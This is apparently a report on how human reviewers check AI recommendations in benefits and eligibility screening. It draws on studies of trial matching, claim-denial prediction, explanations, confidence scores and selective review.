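Clinical trials are structured like the benefits scheme, because a patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe TrialGPT, which gives a verdict for each criterion, along with an explanation and the location of the relevant sentences in the patient's notes. It ran on GPT-4, now an old model. Physicians checked 1,015 of its verdicts and found 87.3% correct, close to the 88.7 to 90.0% that individual experts achieved. In a pilot study where one expert judged each case with the tool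 and another without it, screening took 42.6% less time with the tool.

*Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of AI-assisted screening that found no time saving. Accuracy rose modestly, but the average time per patient chart was 37.4 minutes in one group and 37.8 in the other. Automation bias also limited performance on some criteria. An office therefore can't assume that a tool that finds the evidence will shorten the review, since staff may still read the whole file.

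A very large time saving can mean that little checking is taking place. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a university research programme in which AI scored about 1,200 applications on six criteria and quoted the applicants' statements. One coordinator finished the review in about 4 hours, or about 12 seconds per application. The coordinator can't have compared six quotations with each statement in that time. The coordinator worked in order of total score, so any shortage of attention probably affected applicants with low scores, who were the most likely to lose a place through a scoring error.

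The wording of the requirements also affects how easily software can list findings. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) sets out steps for rewriting the criteria AI uses to screen papers, including splitting compound criteria, turning negative criteria into positive ones and removing any that can't be judged from the available text. A benefits office could likewise split "resident and not in full-time education" into two findings. It can't remove a legal requirement just because the file has too little information to judge it, but it can mark that requirement for a person to investigate.

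### Recording an unsuccessful search

TrialGPT was right about every exclusion criterion that the physicians marked "excluded", but it tended to confuse "not excluded" with "no relevant information". A patient's notes may contain a sentence that proves an exclusion, but they often contain nothing to quote when the patient has never had the disease.

When software rejects a claim because evidence is missing, it should record where it searched. "No proof of payment" is easier to check if the record lists the 14 documents the software read, dated March to June, and the two scans it couldn't read. A reviewer can open the two scans first, and an applicant who paid in February can see why the search failed. Approvals that depend on an absence, such as "no undeclared income", are also easier to check if the record shows which databases the software didn't search.

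Software can also ask for the missing fact instead of recommending rejection. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a tool that classifies patients as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, it emails the investigator, extracts the answer from the reply and classifies the patient again. The test used synthetic cases, so it doesn't show how often busy people would reply. In a benefits office, this design would protect applicants from some false rejections, but someone would still have to decide the claims of those who didn't answer.

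### Reason codes

A reason code, such as "filed too late", directs the reviewer to one fact. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues, 2026) describes software that warns medical providers before they submit a claim that the insurer is likely to deny. The software first estimates the risk of denial for each line of a claim, then suggests reasons from a set of 67 codes. The researchers tested it on 139,615 lines, of which the insurer had denied 33%.

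If staff reviewed the riskiest 20% of lines, they would see 23,189 lines that the insurer later denied and 4,734 false alarms, or about one false alarm for every five denials. Extending the queue to 30% would add 7,376 denials and 6,585 false alarms. The whole queue would then average only 0.37 false alarms per denial, but the added lines would average almost one.

The suggested reasons were much less reliable than the warnings. The correct code came first for 27% of denied lines and was among the top three for 50%. With the choice limited to the five most common codes, the top three included the right one 92% of the time, so an office should ask a vendor how many codes its accuracy figure covers. On lines that the software had flagged and the insurer did deny, the top three included the right code 51% of the time. A reviewer who checked only those three reasons before clearing the line would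 often miss the real problem.

Reason codes therefore help most when staff are deciding whether to uphold or overturn a rejection made on a stated ground. Staff can also use them to find false approvals faster, but not to confirm that an approval is correct. Some codes save more time than others. Staff can check a late-filing warning against the submission date in seconds, but they may have to search the whole claim to check the most common code, "claim lacks information needed for adjudication".

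Some checks don't need a prediction. The software gave one claim line only a 28% risk of denial, but the provider had submitted it with a 276-day delay and the insurer denied it for late filing. Comparing dates could have flagged it. Jadoon and colleagues' data record only what the insurer decided, so a "correct" code is one that matches the insurer's stated reason, which may have been wrong.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

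*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

This kind of check can make even a poor tool useful. In another of their examples, a person who is right 50% of the time works with software that is right 10% of the time. If the person can recognise every correct answer from the software and solves the other cases alone, their accuracy rises to 55% (10% + 90% × 50%).

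The maze also shows the limits of a check. If a drawn path crosses a wall, there may still be another path to the exit. Similarly, if the stated ground for a rejection is false, the applicant may still be ineligible for another reason. To tell which of three exits is nearest, the reviewer has to compare the shortest paths to all three.

Many explanations show which facts influenced the software most. A lender's software might report that income counted for more than age, but this doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This pattern supports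 the argument that explanations help when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so it isn't an independent test.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three science articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

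| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the types of error differed greatly. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every correct answer and missed most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did. People who saw passages caught about twice as many errors but rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out information people needed.

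If the benefits office's reviewers had the same rates on its approvals as in the experiment, those shown passages would catch about 160 of the 200 false approvals but wrongly overturn about 1,200 correct ones. Those shown explanations would catch about 80 and wrongly overturn about 150. Real rates would differ, because errors are much rarer in the office than in the experiment. Still, an office that shows passages should also give reviewers the full file and require a second look before anyone overturns an approval.

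The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations, because the researchers told the AI to justify each answer, even the wrong ones. But Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a related problem with models' ordinary justifications. Among the seven models they compared, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that made their wrong answers harder for raters, mostly other AI models, to spot. In a small test, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one.

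Adding outside information reliably helped, while rewriting the justifications in a clearer style or a less confident tone did not. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which improved the raters' scores on every model and dataset tested. A benefits office can get outside information more easily by comparing the stated income with a tax record.

### What an accurate quotation can leave out

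A quotation helps only if the reviewer reads it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI fact-checker. They rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, but used them less often when they also saw an explanation. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people clicked on sources only 22 to 28% of the time. An office should therefore show the passage beside the finding instead of behind a link.

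A recommendation may also cite a passage that does not exist. Software can check for this by searching the file for the exact words, as the Los Angeles court's assistant does. A real quotation that gives the wrong impression is harder to detect. For example, a rejection may accurately cite a payslip showing income above the limit but still be wrong because a later letter in the same file says that the job has ended.

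*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a procedure that deals with both problems. Code first removes or downgrades findings without enough support. Before anyone publishes a claim about a particular page or insurer, a person checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument. A benefits office could have its software quote the best evidence against each finding. This would help with both approvals and rejections, but an empty "evidence against" box wouldn't prove that no such evidence existed.

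### Stated confidence and the amount left to check

Citations shorten each check, and a confidence score can reduce the number of checks. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work, including extracting facts, screening names and comparing funds. Ahuja wanted to find out how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

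| Instructions to the tool | Output to check | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 100% | 20 of 20 set-ups |
| Also cite sources and state confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also check its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The fall from 100% to 49% in the share of output needing review overstates the reduction in checking. Ahuja counts all output from tools that state no confidence as needing review, because reviewers have no way to choose what to skip. But these plain tools were right 96.2% of the time, so perfect reviewers who checked a random three quarters of the output would have left about 1% of it wrong. Tools with citations and confidence added were no more accurate (94.8%). The reduction in checking comes from sorting the output by confidence, so it doesn't measure how much time citations save.

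The tools' confidence was also a weak guide to whether their answers were right, with an average AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. When the tools summarised real fund filings, the figure was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the other tasks used invented documents that were cleaner than real ones. An error limit that fails in three of 20 set-ups is a poor guarantee for applicants, and with only 20 set-ups for each kind of instruction, the study is too small to establish how often the limit would hold elsewhere.

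An office should also set the limit per file. If 1% of findings are wrong and each approval has five independent findings, about 4.9% of approvals contain at least one wrong finding. Not every wrong finding changes the decision, but 4.9% is nearly twice the share of approvals that are wrong in the invented office.

### Asking people only some of the questions

Instead of skipping whole cases, an office can have people answer only some of the questions about each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. AI rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers chose which human ratings to add. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

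value = *b*² × *v*.

Here *v* is the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings don't predict, and *b* is how strongly that variation affects the paper's overall score. If the AI always rates clarity one point too high, *v* is zero, because a formula can subtract the point. Asking a person for a rating is worthwhile only if the AI can't predict that rating and it affects the overall score.

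Predictions from one AI model's ratings alone missed the average reviewer score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human ratings of three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as using all ten human ratings (0.481). The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: originality, significance, and whether the evidence supported the claims. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger.

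An AI extracted the human ratings in this study from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered selected questions. The same reviews also supplied the scores to predict. In a stricter test that used one reviewer's ratings to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89 to 95% of the possible improvement. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper no matter how many questions follow.

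The method suits judgements of merit, where strengths can offset weaknesses, better than benefits claims, where failing one requirement is enough for rejection. Checking only three of the five requirements would shorten the review of each approval from 15 minutes to 9, but reviewers would miss 40% of the false approvals if failures were spread evenly across the requirements. The rule also leaves out rare problems. It never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects and review a random share of cases in full.

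### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who decides before seeing the recommendation can't simply follow it. Tan and colleagues recommend this order because an AI's reasoning can anchor a person's judgement. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that making people deliberate can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, although they like such measures less. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which these measures didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on AI, so an office should also count how often its reviewers reject correct advice.

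Without a stated ground, the benefits office's reviewers would need 370 hours to check the rejections instead of 190, while the approvals would still take 1,930. If quotations cut each check to 1 minute, reviewers would need about 700 hours for all the files with the findings visible, but 2,300 if they had to judge each file before seeing any of the software's work.

The office could keep much of the time saved by showing the quoted passages and hiding the findings and the recommendation until the reviewer has decided. For example, the reviewer would see the payslip and the income limit, but not the words "income above the limit". This should protect against both false approvals and false rejections, although the choice of passages could still steer the reviewer. Deciding before seeing the recommendation adds less work for judgements of merit, because the reviewer has to read the whole application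 anyway.
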